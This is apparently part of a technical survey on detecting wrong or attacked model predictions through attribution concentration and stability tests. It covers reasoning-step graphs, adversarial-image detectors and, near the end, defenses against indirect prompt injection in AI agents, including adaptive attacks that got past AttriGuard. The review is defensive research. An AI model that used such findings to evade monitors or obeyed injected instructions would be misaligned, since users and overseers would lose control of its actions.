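The graphs beat every baseline on all three tasks. Even so, when mistakes are rare, most of the steps flagged would be correct. Only 1.2 percent of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and catching 95 percent of the wrong steps meant also flagging 37 percent of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, nearly 3,800 would be flagged, and about 114 of those would be wrong.

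Some of the baselines may have been weak. Two detectors trained on hidden states had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.56. Similar detectors in other studies have scored above 0.8, though on different tasks.

The transfer results count against a general rule that wrong steps always have more concentrated graphs. A classifier trained on Boolean logic scored 0.444 on GSM8K, so it tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. If the rule held, a classifier trained on one task should have worked fairly well on the others. Training on all three tasks gave good results on arithmetic and GSM8K, which suggests that the classifier can learn several patterns of failure but not a single one that covers them all.

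The last row of the table uses graphs from the end of the previous step, before the model has written the step in question. On GSM8K, these worked as well as graphs from the end of the step itself. They can't depend on what the model writes next, so much of the signal on GSM8K may reflect difficulty or position in the solution. On arithmetic and Boolean logic, the completed step added information.

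Zhao and colleagues removed one group of measures at a time on the arithmetic task to find out which mattered most. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the node measures, to 0.896 without the global measures, and to 0.909 without the topological ones. The topological measures, which describe the connections that a graph adds to a list of attributions, mattered least. However, the groups overlap, so the drop from removing one understates how well that group would perform alone.

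### Whether wrong steps use more features

The hypothesis concerns how many features it takes to account for a right step compared with a wrong one. In a conference poster, Zhao and colleagues report that right and wrong steps on GSM8K differed by 0.86 standard deviations in the total number of active features, 0.72 in the number left after pruning, and 0.60 in density. The effect sizes are unsigned and the paper does not report which group has more features, so these numbers alone are not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

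The largest of these differences probably has little to do with concentration, because the total number of features mainly reflects the length of the text so far, including the question and the earlier steps. The transcoders keep the 128 strongest features in each of 32 layers, or at most 4,096 per token, however hard or easy the token is. The totals on GSM8K ranged from about 0.5 to 2 million, which corresponds to roughly 120 to 490 tokens.

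That makes length a serious alternative explanation. Discarding everything after the first mistake makes each wrong step the last one kept from its solution, while correct steps come from every position. If the totals in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 0.73, slightly better than the full classifier's 0.70. None of the ten baselines used length or position alone.

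The number of features left after pruning is more relevant because it depends on how influence is distributed. It was mostly between 1,750 and 2,750, so even the more concentrated steps relied on well over a thousand features, counted across all layers and tokens. The software considered at most 4,096 features per graph. A test of the hypothesis would compare the number of features left after pruning for right and wrong steps at the same position, in texts of similar length.

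### Graphs of computer code

He and colleagues applied the same approach to computer code. They built a graph for each line that Gemma-2-2B wrote, and a stronger language model labeled each line correct or incorrect. Using the graphs, they detected incorrect lines with an AUROC of 0.80 in Python, 0.68 in Java and 0.72 in C++, while the best baselines scored 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59.

The results again depended on training with the right kind of example. A classifier trained on one programming language and tested on another scored between 0.53 and 0.62. He and colleagues call this robust generalization because the classifier always scored higher than the model's confidence did. But when tested on C++, the classifier trained on Python scored 0.571, below the best baseline's 0.591.

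He and colleagues also expected a different pattern from the one Guo and colleagues found. They propose that a sound computation has stable hubs that track a program's variables, while an error-prone one is fragmented and has no clear hub. In the retrieval study, a dominant hub was a sign of a wrong answer. Both ideas may be right for their own tasks, since answering from several documents differs from updating a variable, but He and colleagues don't report whether correct lines had stronger hubs.

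### Correcting an error through one feature

A detector can flag a mistake without identifying its cause, so both teams also changed individual features. Zhao and colleagues asked the model to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important measures indicated an unusually strong activation in a late layer. Using the graph, the researchers traced this activation to one feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication.

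They ran the model again up to the mistake and set that feature to zero. The model now added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and reached the correct answer, 147.

In another case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41, but then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1, which gave −41. He and colleagues also corrected a line that could have made a search program run forever. They did this by switching off one feature, which they interpreted as a habit of greedy matching.

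These cases show that one feature can decide whether a step is right. They don't show that mistakes depend on single features more often than correct steps do, because neither team reports how often switching off one feature would make a correct step wrong. In the −42 example, the problem was a feature that was too weak, which a concentration score might not detect. Zhao and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and neither team gives a success rate over a large set of errors.

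Many realistic failures don't result from one clear choice. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers on standard tests and looked for the first token where each went wrong. They required that replacing this token with an alternative put the model back on track, and that the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. Only 17 percent of failures on long tasks for AI agents met both criteria, along with about 20 percent in coding, 21 percent in following instructions and 41 percent in math. Some of the rest may have been excluded only because the criteria were strict. Tan and colleagues then attributed the preference for the wrong token to the input and to hidden states, without transcoders, which was informative for some failures but not all.

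### Sign errors that resist correction

Sign errors are a good test of whether locating an error makes it possible to fix it. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every product and sum correctly but wrote a minus where it needed a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) collected such errors from five models as they calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrated by parts.

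They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured, after every layer, how strongly the model favored that sign over the other. Among errors with a clear preference, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. The lead for correct signs also mostly peaked late, so the location of the peak doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers.

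Agarwal and colleagues then found a direction in the hidden state that represents "minus" and subtracted it at the late layers that contributed most to the sign. The table shows the results for determinants at the strongest setting.

| Model | Errors that peaked late | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Correct minus signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% |
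| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 1% |

The errors in Phi-4 were the easiest to locate but the hardest to change. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 signs across all the models, so the effect in the other four was specific to the minus direction. But it wasn't specific to mistakes, because subtracting the minus direction in those four models flipped a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the ones in wrong solutions.

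In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute almost evenly to the sign the model writes, while the other models rely on a handful. The wrong sign's median logit lead in Phi-4 was 17.8, which makes it more than 50 million times as probable as the right one. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the contributions of the 15 most important layers with their averages, the lead fell by only 1.34.

These errors support one part of the hypothesis and contradict another. The model that spread its credit most widely had the answers that were hardest to change, as expected if spreading credit provides backup. But the answers that resisted change were wrong, and the model gave them with high confidence. A monitor that trusted predictions with widely spread credit would have approved them. The comparison covers only five models and measures credit by layer, so it is weak evidence of a general link between spread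 and resistance to change.

Removing one layer at a time usually had little effect even in the other models. Removing five important layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 in Llama on determinants and by 7.09 on integrals. This pattern resembles the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found.

### Hallucinated buttons on web pages

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a failure with no clear location. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites and gave it a list of the possible actions on each page. The model chose something that wasn't on the list in 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include.

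They first disturbed one component at a time, multiplying each MLP's output by ten or adding noise to each attention head. Some of these changes made valid actions invalid, but the results were strings of nonsense, while the model's natural mistakes name plausible buttons that don't exist. No single component seemed responsible for those natural mistakes.

Changing groups of components didn't help much either. The best combination strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLPs. It corrected 8.9 percent of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4 percent of the valid ones. At those rates, it would correct about 60 actions in the dataset and spoil about 34. Strengthening the heads in layer 27 as well corrected only 5.9 percent and spoiled 27.6 percent.

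The source of the information varied as well. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions, the model often could no longer identify the valid one. But in about half of the valid cases, it had already used the same button in an earlier step and could recover the button's name from the record of that step. Two valid actions can therefore differ in whether the input contains a second copy of the name, even if the model responds to both pages in the same way.

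A detector that read the whole hidden state did much better, predicting hallucinated actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Shifting the hidden state along one such detector's direction, at the point where the model begins to name the button, corrected 85 percent of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones. This is consistent with the finding that changing individual components failed, because one direction can involve many units.

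However, the direction depended on the prompt's format. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, both detection and correction became much less effective.

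## Testing a prediction by changing its most credited features

One can also test a prediction by altering the most credited parts of the input, running the model again and checking whether the answer stays the same, rather than inferring risk from how concentrated the credit is. The methods below alter pixels, words or passages of text, not the model's internal units.

### Masking pixels step by step

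Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) argue in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* that an attacked image's wrong label must come from a small number of highly credited pixels, because the image looks almost the same as the original. This claim is close to the hypothesis. If it is right, removing those pixels should undo the attack, while an ordinary image should keep its label after the same change.

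The procedure computes integrated gradients for the model's label, discards pixels without positive attributions and ranks the rest. It blackens a small share of these pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the model again. If the label stays the same, it blackens a larger share, repeating this until the label changes or no credited pixels remain. At each step it tests only the full set of top pixels, because it assumes that removing a positively credited pixel never helps the prediction. Pixels can interact in a deep network, so the procedure may miss a smaller set that would have changed the label.

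The table shows how often the label changed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels in one step, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest alteration that changes the label.

| Attack | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
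| Carlini-Wagner | 53% | 97% |

Attacked images changed label much more often than clean ones, but a detector with this rule would wrongly flag a third of the clean ImageNet images.

The test worked best on visible patches, which an attacker could print and stick on an object. Jha and colleagues added patches to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A banana patch fooled the classifier on 347 of them, a toaster patch on 376 and a baseball patch on 747. Masking the most credited 0.4 percent of pixels changed the label of 98 to 99.7 percent of the fooled images. Most of the highly credited pixels lay inside the patch, so the credit was concentrated there, though partly because the attacker could change only that area.

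For the other attacks, the label changes are weaker evidence of concentration. An attack that minimizes the change to an image tends to leave the wrong label only narrowly ahead, so almost any disturbance might change the label again. This would explain the high rates for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, but not their lower rates on MNIST. Masking the same number of random pixels would help show whether the label changes come from concentration or from the narrow lead.

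Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training also concentrates attributions, so a concentrated map could come from an attacked image or from a model that resists attack. Jha and colleagues consider the two findings complementary. The masking test might tell these cases apart, because if the model is robust, its label should change less often.

### The attribution-based confidence score

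Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, turn the idea into a score between 0 and 1:

1. Run the model on the input and record its label.
2. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of each feature $x_j$ for that label.
3. Give each feature a sampling probability.
4. Make $S$ altered copies of the input, using these probabilities to choose which features to replace with a baseline value, such as black.
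5. Run the model on the copies. The score is the share that keep the original label.

With a baseline of zero, the sampling probability is

$$P_j=\frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k|A_k/x_k|}$$

Dividing a contribution by $x_j$ gives an approximate slope. In the investment example from Ancona and colleagues, the slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the algorithm would choose the second investment about 90 percent of the time. But setting that investment to zero removes only $10,000 of the $115,000 total, so the change the algorithm is most likely to make isn't always the most damaging.

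Because the probabilities add up to 1, altering each feature independently with its own probability would alter only one feature per copy on average. Changing one pixel rarely changes a photograph's label, so a practical version has to alter more features.

Jha and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailboat. The model still labels the photograph "yawl" after they mask the top 0.2 or 4 percent of the attribution. When the photograph contains a banana patch, the model labels it "banana", but labels many of the altered copies "yawl".

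Attributions help because random sampling is inefficient in high dimensions. Suppose only 20 of an image's 10,000 pixels matter, and the label changes only when a copy alters at least three of them. If each copy alters 20 pixels chosen uniformly at random, fewer than one copy in 100,000 will change the label. If the 20 important pixels instead share 80 percent of the sampling probability equally, nearly every copy will change it. The score therefore measures stability under unusually damaging changes and isn't a calibrated probability that the prediction is right. Jha and colleagues call it a conservative estimate.

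They also report that on ImageNet a few features have relatively high attributions for any decision. In this method, such concentration is normal and makes the test computationally practical. The warning sign is a prediction that changes when those features are changed.

In tests on unfamiliar images, 70 percent of ordinary MNIST digits scored above 0.85, compared with 19 percent of clothing images and 26 percent of images from notMNIST, a set of letters. A detector that flagged every image scoring 0.85 or lower would catch 81 percent of the clothing and 74 percent of the letters, but it would also flag 30 percent of the digits. When the researchers rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, the score and the model's accuracy fell together.

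The scores were also lower on attacked images. The MNIST attacks were FGSM and PGD, and the ImageNet attacks also included DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the three patches. On unfamiliar images, DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients.

The score needs only the trained model, with no training data or separate calibration set. But most of these experiments compare ordinary images with attacked or unfamiliar ones, so they don't show how well the score separates right from wrong answers on ordinary images.

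### Equal concentration, different stability

A hypothetical example with three photographs shows why concentration alone can't replace such a test. A classifier gives each photograph a cat score of 10 by adding up the contributions of its ten regions. Each altered copy is missing one region, chosen with probability proportional to its credit.

| Photograph | Contributions to the cat score | Effective number of regions | Score of the closest rival | Copies that keep the label |
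|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros | 2.4 | 2 | 95 of 100 |
| B | 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros | 2.4 | 5 | 40 of 100 |
| C | Ten contributions of 1 | 10 | 5 | 100 of 100 |

The algorithm picks the largest region 60 times in 100. Removing that region from A or B lowers the cat score to 4, which is still above the rival score in A but below the rival score in B. Photograph A loses its label only when the algorithm removes the region showing the animal's short muzzle, one of the two regions that contribute 0.5. Without it, the fox score jumps from 2 to 10, an effect that the attribution for the cat score does not show.

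A and B are equally concentrated but differ in stability. B and C have the same lead over the closest rival, and they differ in stability too. As long as the rival's score stays fixed, removing region $j$ changes the label when

$$A_j>s_c-s_r$$

where $s_c$ is the score of the chosen class and $s_r$ is the score of its closest rival. A concentration measure describes how large $A_j$ is relative to the other contributions, but it leaves out the lead on the right-hand side. It also misses effects on the rival, like the one in photograph A.

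A warning based on concentration should therefore include a stability test. The attribution can identify the few features worth changing, and the test shows whether the answer depends on them. Detectors that use the dispersion of attributions or the density of gradients should include one too. The test should also improve on concentration alone, which takes almost no computation to measure.

### Unnatural inputs and inaccurate attributions

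Blackening scattered pixels produces images unlike anything in the training data, so the label may change because of the black dots rather than because the original prediction was weak. This test also can't assess evidence that is already black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the pixels of a black cat zero attribution, and blackening them changes nothing.

The test also depends on accurate attributions. If they point to irrelevant pixels, masking those pixels leaves the label unchanged and the prediction looks stable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which considers the attribution-based score as evidence in a safety case, notes that this accuracy "would need to be justified".

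A changed label is also ambiguous, because researchers use the same operation to judge attributions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes the most credited parts of a picture and question first and checks how the model's response changes. A rapid change counts as a sign that the attribution is faithful, but it doesn't imply that the answer was wrong or the input suspicious. If only a cat's ears are visible, a good classifier should change its answer when they are removed.

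*XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, includes a useful control. It compares the effect of masking the top-ranked token with the average effect of masking 20 random ones. If the top-ranked token matters no more than the random ones, the attribution has probably failed, and an answer that stays the same after masking is not reassuring.

### Altering words in text classifiers

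*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It masks a random sample of the words with the steepest gradients, much as the attribution-based score samples pixels, but it does so to remove an attacker's changes before classifying the text rather than to measure confidence.

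In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to keep the altered texts natural. They mask one word at a time, have a language model suggest three replacements, and count how often the replacements change the classifier's label. For a 40-word text, this takes 120 runs of the classifier. Masking only the 30 percent of words with the largest gradients cuts this to 36.

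This saving reduced accuracy only slightly. They tested 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 43 of the 48, F1 fell by no more than half a point, if at all. On news articles, the full version had an F1 between 0.94 and 0.985 for the transformer classifiers BERT and ALBERT.

Replacing words with natural alternatives may matter less than one would expect. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) selected suspicious words in attacked news articles and compared four ways of neutralizing them: a mask, an "unknown" marker, deletion, and a plausible new word. The AUROC ranged from 0.963 to 0.984, and the plain mask did best against all four attacks. BERT learned from texts with masked words, which may explain why masks don't confuse it.

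Which words were masked mattered more, and attributions weren't the best way to choose them. Zhu and colleagues use a separate model trained to detect replaced words. They mask the five words it scores as most likely to have been replaced, then measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. Across three datasets and four attacks, this method's AUROC was 0.965 to 0.989, compared with 0.937 to 0.982 for GradMask, which masks the words with the largest gradients.

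They give two reasons for the difference. In a clean review, the most important words often carry the opinion, so masking them changes the confidence and causes a false alarm. GradMask therefore worked best when it masked only one or two words. In an attacked review, the attacker chose words for their importance to the original label, but the detector can compute importance only for the new, wrong label.

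### Stable wrong answers

A stability test can't catch a mistake that the model repeats after every change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, encountered this problem with ambiguous questions, such as when "the team" won the championship. Their method uses an attribution to pick three words, replaces them with synonyms and measures how much the model's answers disagree.

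The average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.61 to 0.63, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best method that left the question unchanged. A version with fixed rewriting rules and no attributions reached 0.62 to 0.64. Three attribution methods gave results within about 0.02 of one another. Altering the question therefore helped, but using attributions to choose the words added little.

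In one test of the rule-based version on questions about pictures, the detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. In 154 of those, it was unclear which object the question referred to. For 69 of these 154, the model gave at most two different answers across all the rewrites. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had consistently picked one object.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests individual steps of written reasoning. The method slightly changes the vectors that represent the tokens and measures how the probability of each token the model wrote changes. One version changes the vectors at random. The other uses the gradient to choose a direction that should make the whole response less likely, but it shifts every vector rather than singling out a few features.

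The researchers collected 300 faulty responses from each of three models on a math test and on a logic test, then checked whether the first wrong step was among the 10 percent of steps that each method flagged.

| Method | First wrong step found |
|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 15–27% |
| Random changes | 28–40% |
| Changes guided by the gradient | 34–45% |

Gradient-guided changes outperformed random changes in all six comparisons, by 2 to 9 percentage points, but random changes alone produced most of the gain over token probability. The guided changes also took less time, adding 0.28 seconds to a response that took 12.8 seconds to write, compared with 0.90 seconds for 20 random changes.

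Wen and colleagues looked only for the first wrong step because a model may confidently derive later wrong steps from it. The method was also weak at detecting invented facts in biographies, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for checking whether the same claims recurred in several separate responses.

### Tool calls by AI agents

For AI agents, the prediction being tested is an action, such as sending an email, and the features are whole passages of text. The main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads.

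*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes the user's request and each piece of outside content in turn, and measures how much less likely the agent's proposed action becomes. If a piece of outside content influences the action more than the request does, by an adjustable margin, the system cleans that content and has the agent decide again. The attribution determines when to run a more computationally intensive check and on which text.

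*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests stability more directly. It reruns each step with the outside content rewritten to keep its information but be less likely to work as an instruction, and it blocks any tool call that doesn't recur in the rerun. No fixed attack succeeded in tests across four models and two benchmarks, but attacks designed for this defense succeeded 6.6 percent of the time on Gemini-2.5. The defense uses about twice the usual number of tokens.

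However, an action can depend on outside content for good reasons. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The request has most of the influence if the user gives the account number, but the same transfer depends on a banking tool if the agent has to look the number up. In 24 matched cases, moving the required detail from the request to a tool always made the action look more like an attack on a score like CausalArmor's. On average, this changed the score more than switching to an action the user hadn't authorized.

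The survival test didn't solve this problem. On the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1 percent of the authorized actions and 36.3 percent of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds of action could depend on outside content, and neither influence nor survival shows whether the user gave permission.

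## Detecting attacked and unfamiliar inputs from attribution patterns

Some detectors skip the stability test and compute a warning score directly from an input's attributions, or from the gradients used to calculate them. They work if those values differ from normal when an attacker has altered the input or when the input is unlike the training data. Two such detectors, ML-LOO and GAIA, did very well in some of their inventors' tests, but neither score measures concentration.

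### Leave-one-out scores

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives each value in an image a leave-one-out score. This ablation score is the drop in the predicted class's probability when a reference such as zero replaces the value. If setting a value to zero lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, the value's score is 0.02. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so scoring all of them takes 3,072 extra forward passes.

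When Yang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with the Carlini-Wagner method, the images looked the same to people, but their attribution maps changed drastically. The attribution scores also became more widely dispersed, whether measured by standard deviation, median distance from the median, or interquartile range. The interquartile range worked slightly better than the other two measures. Most attacked images had a wider interquartile range than a typical natural image, so the simplest version of the detector flags any image whose interquartile range exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region, where the model's output changes easily.

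### Spread, concentration and confidence

A wider interquartile range can go with more concentration, less concentration or no change. The table gives made-up scores for images with eight pixels.

| Scores of the eight pixels | Interquartile range | Effective number of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One of 0.08, seven of 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four of 0.01, four of 0.03 | 0.02 | 6.4 |
| Four of 0.1, four of 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
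| Three of 0.3, five of 0 | 0.3 | 3 |

The range widens with every row, while the effective number of pixels (calculated from squared shares) rises, stays the same, then falls. The wide ranges of attacked images suggest that scores vary across much of the image, but they don't rule out a few dominant pixels. Jha and colleagues could still be right that an attacked image's label depends on a small number of highly credited pixels.

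Low confidence may also partly explain the wide ranges. Leave-one-out scores are differences in probability, so they shrink as the probability nears 1, as do the probability's slopes. Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, which leaves the wrong label with low confidence, while most natural images are classified with high confidence.

This would explain why the simple version fails when attackers aim for higher confidence. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting that controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. Earlier researchers used it to defeat the LID detector, which examines how a network's internal representations are distributed around an input. Yang and colleagues found that the interquartile range of the output's attributions has the same weakness. They didn't compare this range with the model's confidence alone, which would have shown how much the attributions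 add on low-confidence attacks.

### Adding hidden neurons

To catch confident attacks, Yang and colleagues also look inside the network. An attacked image starts out almost identical to the original and ends up with a different label, so its internal representation must drift away from the original's over the layers. They expected neurons in the middle layers to show signs of uncertainty even when the output doesn't. For a neuron $n$ with activation $f_n$, the score of value $i$ is

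$$\phi^{(n)}_i=f_n(x)-f_n(x_{(i)})$$

where $x$ is the image and $x_{(i)}$ is the same image with value $i$ masked. The masked images have already passed through the network, so these scores need no further forward passes. Each neuron gets its own interquartile range, and a logistic regression learns from natural and attacked images how to weight the ranges. The full method is called ML-LOO, for multi-layer leave-one-out.

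ML-LOO measures how pixels affect internal neurons, but not how much each neuron contributes to the prediction.

For each of several attacks, Yang and colleagues altered 2,000 test images that the model had classified correctly. They trained the detector on half of these and the matching originals, then tested it on the rest. The table shows how many attacked images ML-LOO caught when it wrongly flagged 1 or 10 percent of natural images. DenseNet, like ResNet, is a type of image classifier.

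| Images and network | Carlini-Wagner: AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% | PGD: AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 1.000 | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 99% | 0.999 | 96% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 98% | 0.997 | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 92% | 0.999 | 94% | 99% |
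| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 88% | 0.971 | 21% | 96% |

The AUROCs are all above 0.95, but detection rates differ widely at low false alarm rates. On the last network, ML-LOO caught 88 percent of Carlini-Wagner attacks at a false alarm rate of 10 percent on natural images, but only 7 percent of them at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

A harder test mixed attacks of different strengths. For Carlini-Wagner, Yang and colleagues chose settings that gave attacked and natural images comparable confidence, which removes the easiest clue. They trained each detector on the mixture and tested it on weak, mixed and strong attacks. The other three detectors were LID, one based on Mahalanobis distance (how far an input's internal features lie from those of each class, allowing for correlations), and one that combines density estimates with a measure of uncertainty.

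| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ML-LOO, AUROC | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 0.711 | 0.641 |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed | 0.840 | 0.649 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| PGD, low confidence | 0.767 | 0.606 |
| PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 0.813 |
| PGD, high confidence | 0.996 | 0.962 |

ML-LOO was the best detector in every comparison, so the hidden neurons seem to carry information beyond confidence. But when confidence was roughly matched, its AUROC on Carlini-Wagner attacks fell from 0.995 to 0.840, and it caught only a quarter of these attacks at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

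The detector must also catch attacks it wasn't trained on. Trained only on Carlini-Wagner attacks, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.992 on DeepFool and 0.994 on the Boundary attack, which uses only the model's final answers. It did worse on PGD (0.879) and the one-step FGSM (0.796). At a 1 percent false alarm rate, it caught 4 percent of FGSM attacks, compared with 82 percent when it was trained on them.

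### Denser gradients on unfamiliar images

*GAIA* (Jinggang Chen and colleagues, 2023) is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than attacks, and it uses the network's internal units. It starts from the idea that a model's prediction should be hard to explain when the model has never learned the object in the input. The method computes the gradient of the output with respect to every position in the network's feature maps and derives two scores from these gradients.

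The first score, GAIA-Z, counts the gradients that aren't zero. For a feature map with $W\times H$ positions $A_{ij}$ and a predicted class with raw score $S_c$, the density is

$$z=\frac{\#\{(i,j):\partial S_c/\partial A_{ij}\neq0\}}{W\times H}$$

GAIA-Z squares the densities of all the feature maps, adds the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a network has two feature maps with four positions each. If a familiar image gives one nonzero gradient in the first map and two in the second, the densities are 0.25 and 0.5 and the image scores 0.56. An unfamiliar image with three and four nonzero gradients scores 1.25.

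Unfamiliar images had far fewer zeros than familiar ones, especially in deeper layers. This is evidence against the hypothesis, because it means the output was sensitive to more units when the model was given something it hadn't learned.

However, a unit with a nonzero gradient may deserve little or no credit. GAIA-Z treats a slope of 0.001 like a slope of 10, and a unit with a steep slope contributes nothing if its activation is zero. An unfamiliar image could therefore have many nonzero gradients and still get most of its score from one unit. A zero gradient doesn't rule out credit either. Chen and colleagues prove that a unit deserves no credit if its gradient is zero throughout the analysis, but GAIA-Z checks the gradient at only one point. The capped unit described earlier produced the whole output despite having a zero slope at that point.

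The second score, GAIA-A, averages the gradients within each feature map. On unfamiliar images, these averages were noisier and included more outliers. GAIA-A uses the log probabilities of all classes, not just the predicted one. It also divides each average by the square root of a similar average for the network's last feature map, because the two tend to move in opposite directions on unfamiliar images. Like GAIA-Z, it then squares the results, adds them and takes the square root.

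Outliers in a few channels seem closer to concentration, but the total can't distinguish them from a general increase, even though squaring gives them extra weight. The total is the square root of the summed squares, so ten channels with values of 1 give about 3.2, and so does one channel with a value of 3.2 and nine with values of zero. Doubling every value doubles the total but leaves the concentration unchanged.

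### Which score won where

Chen and colleagues compared both scores with methods that also need no retraining. Maximum softmax probability is the model's ordinary confidence. Energy combines the raw scores of all classes into one number, and GradNorm measures the size of the gradients of the network's weights. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images for the CIFAR networks and four for ImageNet. The figure in brackets is FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of familiar ones.

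| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | ImageNet, BiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.895 (51%) | 0.743 (83%) | 0.793 (77%) |
| Energy | 0.922 (40%) | 0.742 (83%) | 0.827 (71%) |
| GradNorm | 0.714 (64%) | 0.605 (86%) | 0.863 (55%) |
| GAIA-Z | 0.993 (3%) | 0.949 (29%) | 0.869 (53%) |
| GAIA-A | 0.975 (13%) | 0.864 (69%) | 0.919 (37%) |

On the two CIFAR networks in the table, GAIA-Z, which counts nonzero gradients, did better than GAIA-A, which uses channel averages. GAIA-A did better on ImageNet. The ranking depends on the network as well as the dataset, since GAIA-A beat GAIA-Z by 0.934 to 0.903 on another CIFAR-100 network, a WideResNet. Both scores beat the three baselines on average, but ASH, which reshapes the activations and needs careful tuning, did slightly better than GAIA-A on ImageNet.

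The averages also hide weak results. On ImageNet, GAIA-Z detected pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.979, but its AUROC for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals was 0.842, below the 0.876 of plain confidence. Performance also depended on the layer, and GAIA-Z did no better than guessing in the first of the ImageNet network's four blocks.

In one control experiment on ImageNet, GAIA-A used the gradients of only the predicted class, and its AUROC dropped from 0.919 to 0.781, slightly below that of plain confidence. Most of its advantage therefore came from including the other classes and from the division, rather than from the explanation of the model's own answer.

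### Clipping activations and pruning contributions

Other methods change how the network computes its scores, so that scores drop more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. ReAct (2021) clips every activation above a threshold, because unfamiliar inputs often produce abnormally large ones. DICE (2022) keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most to each class on the training data. LINe (2023) combines the two ideas, using approximate Shapley values to choose which neurons to keep for each class. All three then calculate a score, such as energy, from the modified network's outputs.

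The effects of clipping and pruning are easiest to compare in a toy layer with twelve units, each with a weight of 1. Suppose units 1 to 3 usually supply the evidence for a class. The table shows three inputs that get the same score from the unmodified network.

| Input | Active units | Effective number of units | Score | Clipped at 3 | Units 1–3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Units 1–3, at 3 each | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
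| Unfamiliar, concentrated | Unit 4, at 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, spread out | Units 4–12, at 1 each | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

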